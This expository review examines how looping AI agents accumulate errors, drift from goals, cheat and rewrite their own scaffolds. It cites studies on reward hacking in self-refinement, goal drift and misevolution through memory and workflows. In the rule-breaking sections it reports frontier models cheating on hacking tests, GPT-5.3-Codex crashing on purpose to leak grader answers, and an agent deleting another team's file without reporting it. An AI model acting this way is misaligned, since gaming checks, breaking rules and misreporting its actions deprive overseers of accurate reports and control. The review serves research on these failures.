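S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, s sets the overall scale, and k describes how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and at about 0.37 for people, and concluded that models "don't accumulate errors and get worse". Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the rate probably falls. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 15% of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is still above the measured 27 minutes, but much closer to it than the 93 minutes implied by a constant rate.

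The data do not show that an agent becomes more reliable during a task, so they are not evidence that a long loop is safer in its second hour than in its first. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same falling curve. Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time at each step of easy tasks and 10% of the time at each step of hard ones, and that half the tasks are of each kind. The average failure rate at the first step is 5.5%. After 20 steps, the average has dropped to 2.2% because most of the runs still going are on easy tasks, even though the agent has not become more reliable at either kind.

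Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works it out in full and proves that a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any true k of 0.6 or more, including values above 1. METR therefore cannot rule out a failure rate that rises during each task, however precisely it measures the curve.

METR's results are direct evidence that tasks differ in this way. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six independent runs of a task would all have the same outcome only about 3% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that the time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty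 for AI. Tasks that take a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard, and difficulty rises steadily with length only beyond that range. Many failures that look like random accidents in a long run therefore happen because the agent cannot do the task, and it would fail again if someone restarted it.

Repeated runs of the same task give more information than a single run about whether the failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, four separate runs of a one-hour task all succeed as often as one run of a four-hour task, even if tasks vary in difficulty, as long as longer tasks are not harder per minute. The task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row should then be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. An analysis of METR's runs, cited by Zhao, found it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model this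 corresponds to a k of about 1.6, meaning the failure rate rises as the task goes on. A separate team using repeated runs also found values of k above 1.

These results reverse Hamilton's, but they too depend on an assumption, that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data cannot confirm this, because each task has only one length and METR records only whether the agent finished it. Finding out what happens during a run requires experiments that score every step.

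### What happens to accuracy inside a run

Sinha and colleagues designed a task simple enough that any failure would come from carrying out the steps, not planning them. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best in this first test, made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far above the rate on turn one, so the models got worse as the task went on.

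Accuracy could fall because the input grows with every turn and models often do worse with longer inputs, or because the models react to their own earlier mistakes. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history given to the models, controlling the share of wrong answers in it, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy still fell somewhat in smaller models, but very large ones were nearly perfect. With more wrong answers in the history, accuracy fell further in all the models, including the largest. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training rewards a model for continuing a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors contains another error.

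This is error amplification in the strict sense, because the experimenters changed only the past errors, and this caused later errors. It also shows that a better model does not automatically have a lower m, since increasing model size reduced the harm from long inputs but not from past errors.

Training the model to reason before it answers made a larger difference. At turn 100, versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning first were about equally accurate whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training these models with rewards for correct results may make them less likely to continue a pattern, and the software removes their earlier reasoning from the history, so each turn starts more or less afresh. Removing old turns also helped models without this training, but telling them to verify their answers did not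 fully solve the problem. The leading agents of late 2026 all use reasoning models, so the effect of earlier errors is probably much weaker in them than in the models that ran Auto-GPT.

The task was artificial, however, and the model could easily ignore a wrong total in the chat history because it could still look up the next number correctly. A wrong edit to a shared file is harder to ignore because the next step has to use that file. Reasoning may keep an agent from imitating its mistakes but not from building on them.

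Reasoning models can still lose accuracy on longer tasks for other reasons. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. In the pilot, which ran both versions of 100 chains eight times each, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The effect also appeared in three further experiments, including one with a second model, gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the chain had 96.

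The failure rate also rose within the longer runs. In the pilot, the share of runs that got all 48 steps right was 49.5 percentage points lower than it would have been with a constant failure rate. On gpt-oss-20b, the shortfall for the 96-step chains was 13.2 points.

Most of the loss on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. In one experiment, longer lists added 11.5 points of loss, asking for more answers added 1.3, and an extra sentence in the instructions removed 3.3, for a total of 9.5. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for only about half of the loss. These runs were single long calls without tools, so they are weak evidence of how an agent recovers from a mistake. But they show that p can rise with the size of a task, even before any error has spread. They also undermine the assumption behind the k of 1.6, since a task's early steps can be harder because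 more steps follow.

Together, the two sets of experiments make the optimistic reading of METR's curve hard to defend, because the models in both did not become more reliable just by getting through the earlier steps. Longer horizons come mainly from lower error rates at every point in a task, as Hamilton also found when comparing older and newer models.

### Checking without outside help

A loop can include a step in which the model reviews its own work, and early developers hoped that enough review would fix its errors. Huang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by asking a model a question, asking it to find problems with its answer, and then asking it to answer again. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two, because it changed more answers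 from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

Some earlier studies reported gains from self-correction, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This keeps the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, and an agent on a real job doesn't have those answers. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that such a stopping rule changes the problem being tested. It recommends separately counting the errors a model fixes and the right answers it spoils, which is sensible because a single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of each occurred.

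Huang's 2023 study tested an earlier generation of models and is no longer good evidence that models cannot correct themselves. Developers have since trained models with rewards for reaching correct answers, and these models often abandon an approach that leads to a contradiction and start again before giving a final answer. Sinha and colleagues measured how much written reasoning helps on a single turn by increasing the number of words that a model had to look up and add at once. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed at more than six words. With it, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

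Self-review can still miss errors that come from the model's own false beliefs. A model may make a mistake because it misremembers how a programming library works, and when it reviews the code, it will rely on the same false memory. If the 100-step loop with a 1% error rate gets two independent reviews that each catch 90% of errors, only 1 error in 100 gets through both, and the chance of a clean run is 99%. But if half the errors come from false beliefs that the reviewer shares, and no review catches those, the chance of a clean run is 60%, and a third or a tenth review would hardly raise it.

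### Why a compiler or a test changes the result

A compiler turns source code into a program a computer can run, and it rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. This check does not depend on the model's own assessment of the code. If the agent calls a function that does not exist, the compiler reports an error, however plausible the function's name looks. Tests provide the same kind of independent check on how the code behaves, as in the login example.

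Outside feedback therefore helps an agent fix more of the errors that self-review misses. The agent also leaves correct work alone more often, because it has no reason to change a program that passes its tests. An agent that runs the tests after each edit finds a mistake before other edits depend on it, so it has less to untangle than one that runs them only at the end.

Feedback between attempts does not always help. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) gave Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 real software bugs. After each round, some agents learned nothing about their previous attempt, some saw their previous edit, and some saw the edit and a list of the tests that still failed. The three groups' results did not clearly differ. This may be because a coding agent can already run tests during each attempt, so the list added little.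 The result also fits METR's finding that an agent fails some tasks every time, since knowing that a fix is wrong helps only if the agent can find a better one.

Tests also catch only the errors they were written to detect. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 result that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes by recent agents that had passed all the tests in a standard benchmark. A loop that runs until its tests pass will therefore remove only the errors the tests detect, and later work may build on the rest. Errors that raise the score are worse because the loop will select for them, which makes them a problem of goals as much as of accuracy.

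### Whether more agents help

Adding more agents is a natural response when one agent cannot catch its own mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement. By its measure of how far errors spread, agents that worked separately and then pooled their results amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent. The figure was 4.4 when a central agent assigned the work and checked the results. These are not ratios of failed tasks, since an agent that fails 40% of its tasks alone could not fail 17 times as often in a team. The difference is still informative because the central agent could catch errors before they reached the final answer.

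The effect depended on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, central coordination improved performance by about 81%. On planning tasks in which every step depends on the one before, every team arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Splitting a chain of dependent steps makes each agent rely on another's summary of what has happened so far, and information can be lost at each handover.

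Another option is to give several agents the same task and take a vote, which works well if the agents make different errors. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested this with 30 agents, five for each combination of two Claude models and three prompts. The average agent failed 35.6% of the 55 tasks. If failures were independent and all tasks equally hard, half or more of the agents would fail together on only about 7% of tasks. On at least one task, all 30 failed, and a majority failed on 23 of the 55, or 42%, so a vote would have done no better than the average agent.

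The researchers take this as a sign that copies from one model family share blind spots. That is probably part of the explanation, since the copies have the same or similar weights and learned from the same data. But some of the bugs may be too hard for any current model, and we can't tell which bugs those are by testing agents from only one company. A vote among models from different companies on the same tasks would settle this, but the researchers did not run one. Either way, when a coding agent's sub-agents all run on its own model, agreement among thirty of them is weaker evidence than thirty independent opinions would be.

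Another line of work suggests that some errors in long runs do vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, ran models many times on the same questions and split their error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. They found that incoherence rose as models reasoned or acted for longer. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but not reliably so on hard ones. On this evidence, when a capable agent fails late in a long run, the failure will often look more like an accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

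Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the agent improves. If bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.05, incoherence doubles from 25% to 50% while total error drops from 0.40 to 0.10. Errors that come mostly from variance can still do harm, because a random mistake can be amplified as easily as a consistent one. The distinction matters in practice mainly because averaging or voting over several attempts should reduce variance, as Hägele and colleagues found, but will not reduce bias. The failures on the 23 bugs that most of the Claude agents got wrong were largely due to bias.

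### Where loops remove errors and where they amplify them

A loop removes errors when something outside the model reveals them quickly, and the agent can undo the faulty step and knows how to do better. Much programming meets these conditions, and agents have improved fastest there. A loop amplifies errors when later steps have to rely on unchecked earlier ones. Research plans, long reports and summaries of other agents' work often depend on such steps, since a weak assumption on the first page may cause no visible failure until someone acts on the conclusion.

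On METR's newest tasks, models kept improving exponentially on some capabilities but remained weaker on tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither job has a test that an agent can run to check its work.

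Figures from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with those that OpenAI and Google reported for their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because Naam estimated the METR horizons from a separate index of model ability, and the companies measured theirs in their own ways. Even if the real gap is several times smaller, success on well-specified tasks is a poor guide to how long a loop can run unaided in ordinary work.

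An agent can't repair some errors whatever feedback it gets, such as sending the wrong email or deleting a database that has no backup. For such actions the repair rate is zero, and LeCun's arithmetic applies in its original form. About 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 10,000 calls takes about 80 irreversible actions. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 55%, even if the agent corrects every other mistake.

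## Does an agent drift from what was asked as it loops and learns?

An agent can carry out each step competently and still end up doing something its user didn't want. If it works towards a test score or a customer rating, it may find ways to raise it without helping the user. It may also drift from its original instructions during a long run. And an agent that keeps notes can carry a bad habit from one task into later ones.

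### How feedback turns a loop into an optimiser

When a loop includes a score, the agent changes its work on each pass and builds on the changes that raised the score. Suppose each draft's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and quality and error vary equally from draft to draft. If an agent writes 100 drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one, that draft will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical one, but its score will make the improvement look twice as large. Quality still rises in this example, but it can fall when the easiest ways to raise the score make the work worse.

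Pan, He and colleagues (2024) found this drift in essay editing, in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They used one model as both judge and author for 23 college application essays. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and the author rewrote the essay in response. After five rounds, human graders scored every version using the same criteria, and no grader saw two versions of the same essay. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores and stayed high in the last round, when the human scores fell. They call this in-context reward hacking because it develops within the model's input while the weights stay the same.

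GPT-3.5 also graded each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and comments, and these scores stayed close to the human ones. The model could therefore grade the essays reasonably well in a single call, and the inflated scores came from the accumulated drafts and comments.

Whether the judge and author saw the same history mattered more than its length. Scores became inflated when both saw one previous round, and more so when both saw three. When one saw one round and the other saw three, the gap between the judge and the human graders was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model with the same history come to misread the grading criteria in the same way.

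With GPT-4, the inflation was smaller and the human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are now old, so the experiment shows that the effect exists but is a poor guide to its size today. Model and human scores rose together for grammar and punctuation but diverged for depth, detail and style, which may be the experiment's most useful finding. The loop worked best where mistakes were easy to identify, as they are in code that a compiler can check.

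A more accurate judge would not solve every problem of this kind. In 2024, Alexander Pan and other researchers had a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to attract more engagement from simulated readers. The tweets also became more toxic. An accurate measure of engagement would not have prevented this, because it would not measure toxicity.

### Whether the original goal fades

In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its original instructions over time. Their agents managed simulated stock portfolios. An agent might be told to maximise profit, while news and messages during the run pushed it towards cutting emissions. Over runs of more than 100,000 tokens, every agent they tested tended to drift more when it had to adapt under such pressure. They linked this drift to pattern-matching,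 because agents became more likely to continue patterns in their input as a run went on. Sinha and colleagues found the same tendency with arithmetic mistakes.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and found that newer models drifted much less. Its drift score runs from 0 to 1 and, for an agent that invests its whole budget, equals the share of its money in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps under pressure, every model except GPT-4o-mini, the oldest tested, stayed at or close to zero.

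The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps and gave its whole history to newer models, each of which continued for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly went on drifting. Models that reason before they answer resisted better, though only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. The models that failed had kept to the goal through 30 steps of their own work, so the content of their input mattered more than the number of steps. Users can create the same situation in ordinary work if they start a session with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one when the first starts making mistakes.

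Some of the measured drift probably came from confusion about the instructions. In one version, agents had to cut emissions for 32 steps and then switch to making a profit. Most newer models recognised the switch, but those that took over from GPT-4o-mini often put only their new money into profitable stocks and kept the stocks they already held. GPT-5-mini also drifted after taking over under a vaguer prompt, but it stopped drifting when the prompt said that the whole budget, including existing stocks, had to serve the goal.

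An agent's own history can also keep it from following a new instruction. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the standing instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched to the new goal. An operator who edits a running agent's instructions can't assume that the agent will follow the new ones.

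### Agents that know the rules and break them

Agents sometimes depart from instructions they have not forgotten. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, checked its tests of hacking ability for cheating, which it defined as going outside a task's scope or doing something the rules explicitly forbade. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat, but all five frontier models did, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and they called it wrong less than half the time when asked afterwards. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about forbidden actions and then taking them. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but treated its own actions as acceptable exceptions. Both models referred to the rules while breaking them, so the instructions had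 not faded from their input.

Clearer rules reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises with three different prompts (1,518 runs). When the prompt didn't mention cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% honestly. They passed the rest by methods such as finding published solutions online or reading answer files in the test software. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the original cheating may have come from unclear instructions, since a web search isn't obviously cheating unless the rules forbid it. But eight models still passed exercises by cheating under the strictest prompt, and four models cheated more under a stricter prompt.

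Agents are under even more pressure when they spend hours trying to raise a score. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 12 or 24 hours to build another agent that would do well in one of five areas, such as competition mathematics or software repair. They could submit versions to a service that scored them on practice questions, but the final score came from questions the coding agents never saw.

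Only 5 of the 39 combinations of model and area in the challenge beat the average of a human-designed agent. The best runs had more time between submissions, and the number of submissions barely predicted success, so testing against the score more often did not help much.

An auditing model flagged five of the 117 runs (three per combination) for cheating. None of the five raised its final score, because Lu and colleagues kept the answers on a separate system. While developing the benchmark, they saw GPT-5.3-Codex submit an agent that crashed on purpose and put a practice question into its error message. The service returned the whole message, which also contained the correct answer. GPT-5.3-Codex then did the same for all 591 practice questions. It could have written the crashing program in one call, but it needed feedback to learn that the leak worked and repeated submissions to collect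 the answers. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research agent that rewrites its own code, has also gamed its own checks.

Lu and colleagues also asked models to find and exploit weaknesses in the scoring system, and the models refused almost every time. So they instead set the usual task but withheld the access key that the new agent needed to call a model. The builder broke the rules in seven of eight runs and built a valid agent without the key in the other. A tester who relied on the refusals would therefore have reached the wrong conclusion about how these models behave during a task, though eight runs in a situation designed to tempt the agent cannot show how often such rule-breaking happens in practice.

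Rates of cheating differ greatly between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

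| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

All these models worked as agents on the same scenarios, so looping alone cannot explain a nearly eightyfold difference. The loop gives every model the opportunity to cheat, but training probably has the largest effect on how often it does. If so, developers can reduce cheating without giving up loops. At Astra's rate, though, an operator who starts a thousand runs should still expect about eight to involve cheating.

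### What an agent carries into its next task

In the cases described so far, any drift would end with the run unless it left something behind. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the agent itself changes. They coined the term "misevolution" for harmful changes that result from an agent's own updates, and tested four pathways: the model's weights, the agent's memory, its tools and its workflow. These correspond roughly to θ, m, T and g in Ren and colleagues' notation. The weights stayed frozen in all the experiments on memory, tools and workflow.

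| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After a simple remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: lessons from fixing bugs | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: records of past ratings | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow: optimised for coding | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Tools: made by the agent | Unsafe outcomes on reuse | No comparison | 65.5% | Not tested |
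| Tools: imported with hidden malicious code | Projects refused (Qwen3-235B) | No comparison | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Weights: self-training (Absolute-Zero, 7B) | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |

The best-known result, in the first row, comes from SE-Agent, a coding agent that draws lessons from its past attempts and uses them in later ones. Shao and colleagues had it work through a standard set of software bugs for three rounds, using the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, and then tested it on 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 159 of them without the lessons in its input, but only 87 with the lessons. The attack success rate, the share of requests for which it produced the harmful code, rose from 0.6% (1 request) to 20.6% (33 requests). The other 40 responses it gave with the lessons were neither refusals nor successful attacks, so the drop in refusals overstates the increase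 in usable malicious code.

This result is surprising because the lessons were about repairing software. Pages of coding strategies may have made the next request look like one more coding job. The agent still produced malicious code only when someone asked for it, so the result doesn't mean that it had acquired a harmful goal. The experiment compared the lessons only with no memory, so we can't tell whether the lessons themselves caused the effect or whether any long text about programming would have done the same.

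Another experiment tested whether agents would learn shortcuts from past success. In each of 40 cases across sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the model received a record of earlier actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, took actions that worked against the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the records, none of the seven models did so. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breaths.

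People had written those records, so the researchers also let an agent build its own. The agent, which used Qwen2.5-72B, handled 100 rounds of simulated customer service, and the researchers tested its safety with ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Ten queries measure safety only roughly, but the researchers could use the logs to trace the change to one event that a person reading the conversation might have considered trivial.

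### Changes to workflow, tools and weights

The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for better arrangements of model calls. It started with a single call that answered coding questions. After 20 rounds, the workflow had three separate attempts and a final call that combined them or chose the best. Refusals of harmful requests dropped from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final call tended to choose the most detailed answer, and for a request to write malware, the most detailed answer is often the most dangerous.

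A rough calculation suggests that much of this drop could occur without any single call becoming less likely to refuse. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of refusal, and the final call always chose an answer over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did. The resulting refusal rate would be 0.363³, or about 4.8%, close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are not independent, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the calculation shows how a scaffold can weaken a safeguard by trying several times and discarding the refusals.

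To test tool-making, Shao and colleagues first gave an agent a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, for which it might write a reusable tool. They then gave it a similar task with a hidden danger. For example, an archive can contain a file whose name directs it outside the intended folder, so that unpacking the archive overwrites a system file. Across eight models, the second task had an unsafe outcome 65.5% of the time on average. The figure of over 76% in their introduction is for GPT-4o, the worst of the eight.

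About half of the failures came from a flaw in the tool itself, and the rest came from using a sound tool without the necessary checks. The experiment did not include agents that wrote a new tool each time, so it cannot show that keeping tools makes agents less safe. An agent that writes insecure code will do so whether or not it saves the code, but saving it means that one mistake can affect many later tasks, including ones the tool was never suitable for. In one case, an agent made a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

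Agents did even worse when importing tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn each one into a tool. GPT-4o refused only one sample. But when the prompt told the agent to assess the project's safety first, refusals rose from 7.3% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.7% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apparently, these models could recognise much of the danger but did not look for it unless asked. However, the refusal rates alone cannot rule out that the instruction made the models refuse clean projects too.

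Self-training changed the weights, so those agents belong with successors. Every self-trained model that Shao and colleagues tested had become less safe, even though the data it generated for its training contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually in two models they followed for 200 training steps, whereas memory had caused a sudden change. This difference suggests that the two pathways need different kinds of monitoring.

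Single instructions meant to fix the memory and workflow problems recovered only part of what was lost. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently restored 20 of the 72 lost refusals. Additional safety training also did not return the self-trained model to its original level. These were first attempts, so they don't show that the problem is hard to fix, but a reminder in the prompt was not enough.

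### Is the cause looping, memory or a long context?

The experiment with hand-written records partly answers this question. Each test was one new query with the records already in the prompt, so a single call could produce the failure without any looping or persistence. The handovers in Menon and colleagues' study support the same conclusion, since a model could inherit drift from a history it had not helped create.

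In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) also kept the weights fixed and added a record of past choices and rewards to each prompt. Their agents could solve mathematics problems directly, losing 0.2 points, or with a programming tool, losing 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool is therefore worth using on an easy problem only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by at least about 42 percentage points, compared with 10 on a hard problem.

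After experience with easy problems, the agents used the tool less on hard ones. A version of the small model Qwen3-4B trained to use tools had used it on 57.3% of hard problems, but this fell to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. For GPT-4.1-mini, tool use fell from 58.6% to 47.1%. Han and colleagues interpret this as alignment giving way to self-interest. It looks more like an ordinary mistake in generalising, because the agents learned that easy problems don't need the tool and wrongly applied that lesson to hard ones. The practical danger is similar either way, since an agent could learn from many routine jobs that a safety check is a waste of time.

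Their experiment with groups shows that looping can increase or reduce bad behaviour, depending on what the loop rewards. Eight agents chose in each of three rounds whether to collude, and all of them saw the results. When collusion needed only two or four agents to succeed, it spread, even among agents trained to avoid it. When it needed six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion often fell to almost nothing.

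Other agents' behavior may have a similar influence. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that, in a Harvard-affiliated study, 94% of coding agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only legitimate work. A news summary is weak evidence for such a large effect, but the finding fits the other results, which also depend more on what is in the input than on how many times the model has run.

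The length of a history is harder to separate from its content. Pan and colleagues' essay scores were more inflated with longer shared histories, and inherited drift was worse after 32 steps than after 16. But in both experiments, a longer history also contained more of the misleading pattern. Shao and colleagues' result with SE-Agent has the same weakness. A good test would give one agent its own lessons, a second agent the same amount of unrelated text, and a third agent the first agent's lessons in a single call. If the first and third failed equally often and the second did not fail, the content of the lessons would be the cause.

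These results mostly support the sceptic's reply that the same text would cause the same failure in a single call. But a loop can produce text that no tester would think to try. Someone who read SE-Agent's notes on fixing bugs would have had little reason to expect the agent to become more willing to write malware.

Persistence also matters because one bad lesson can affect many later tasks. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of picking up a bad lesson in each task. If it forgets everything after each task, an average of 0.1 tasks in 100 will be affected. If it keeps the lesson, and the lesson affects that task and every later one, the average rises to about 5. For N tasks and a small chance q, the expected number is about q × N(N + 1)/2. Doubling the number of tasks therefore roughly quadruples the expected harm, and harm per task rises even though the model is no worse at any of them. The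 calculation assumes that nobody notices the lesson, which is why regular review of an agent's memory is worth more than the small effort involved suggests.

### How artificial the tests are

Many of these experiments put agents in situations designed to make them fail. Shao and colleagues wrote records in which the wrong action had always worked, and Han and colleagues' games rewarded collusion whenever enough agents took part. Some situations are so strange that the model may suspect a test. In *SCARCE* (2026), a study of teams of coding agents, GLM-5.3 sometimes had to bid for working time when it had zero seconds left before its deadline. In its private reasoning, the model then considered whether the scenario was a test of its honesty and concluded that it should state the constraint openly. Such suspicion can lead an agent to behave better in an experiment than it would in ordinary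 use.

The SE-Agent experiment is more realistic because the agent was a working research system that wrote its own lessons, which it learned from real software bugs. Only the malicious requests came from a safety test. But the experiment covered only one agent with one model, so it doesn't show that a drop of 45 percentage points is typical.

Shao and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that newer models stick to their goals better, and Gray Swan's show that the best ones now rarely cheat. But neither group tested agents that had accumulated months of their own notes, in which misevolution would be most likely to appear. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) does examine misevolution through growing memory and toolsets, among other risks.

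Reports from ordinary users provide a loose check on the laboratory results. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about agents, which an AI model sorted into overlapping categories. The largest category, with 1,566 reports, is overeagerness. Another 622 reports describe destructive actions, and 217 describe reward hacking. About 79% of the incidents caused little or no harm, while 121 caused severe or irreversible harm. Nobody knows how many runs succeeded without a complaint, so these counts cannot be used to calculate a rate. Only 24 reports involve an agent modifying itself, perhaps partly because few people yet use agents that can.

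## How does an agent rewrite its own scaffold, and what has that achieved?

Since 2023, researchers have built several agents that can edit their own code, including their tools, the way they check their answers and the rules for when they stop. All of the systems below rewrite only the scaffold and leave the model unchanged. Most of them make an edit, test the new version and build on versions that do well.

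### From proof to testing

The older idea was to allow a rewrite only when a proof supported it. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that starts with two parts. One acts in the world and collects rewards, and the other searches for proofs about the program itself. The designer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what is known about the environment, and the rewards and costs of actions. The search looks for a piece of new code together with a proof of one theorem:

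expected reward from switching to the new code now > expected reward from leaving the program as it is

When the machine finds such a proof, it runs the new code, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side accounts for every better rewrite that the unchanged program might find later, so the machine passes up a small gain if it would do better to keep searching. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite it makes is the best available, given its axioms and resources.

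A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Some improvements are unprovable in principle, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Agents built on language models face a much larger practical obstacle. Whether a tool that runs tests would help a coding agent, for example, depends on how a model with billions of weights responds to it, and nobody has axioms from which to derive that. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and notes that a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another.

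Instead of requiring a proof that a change helps, they therefore have their system make the change, run the new version on a set of tasks and check the score. This gives up the guarantee that a proof would provide, because a version can score higher by luck. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, its score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Among dozens of versions, some will score several points above their true success rate.

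### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents, each stored as Python code. The first agent was simple on purpose. It had one tool for running commands and another for editing files, which could only view or overwrite a whole file at a time. In the main experiment, the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Each round has five steps:

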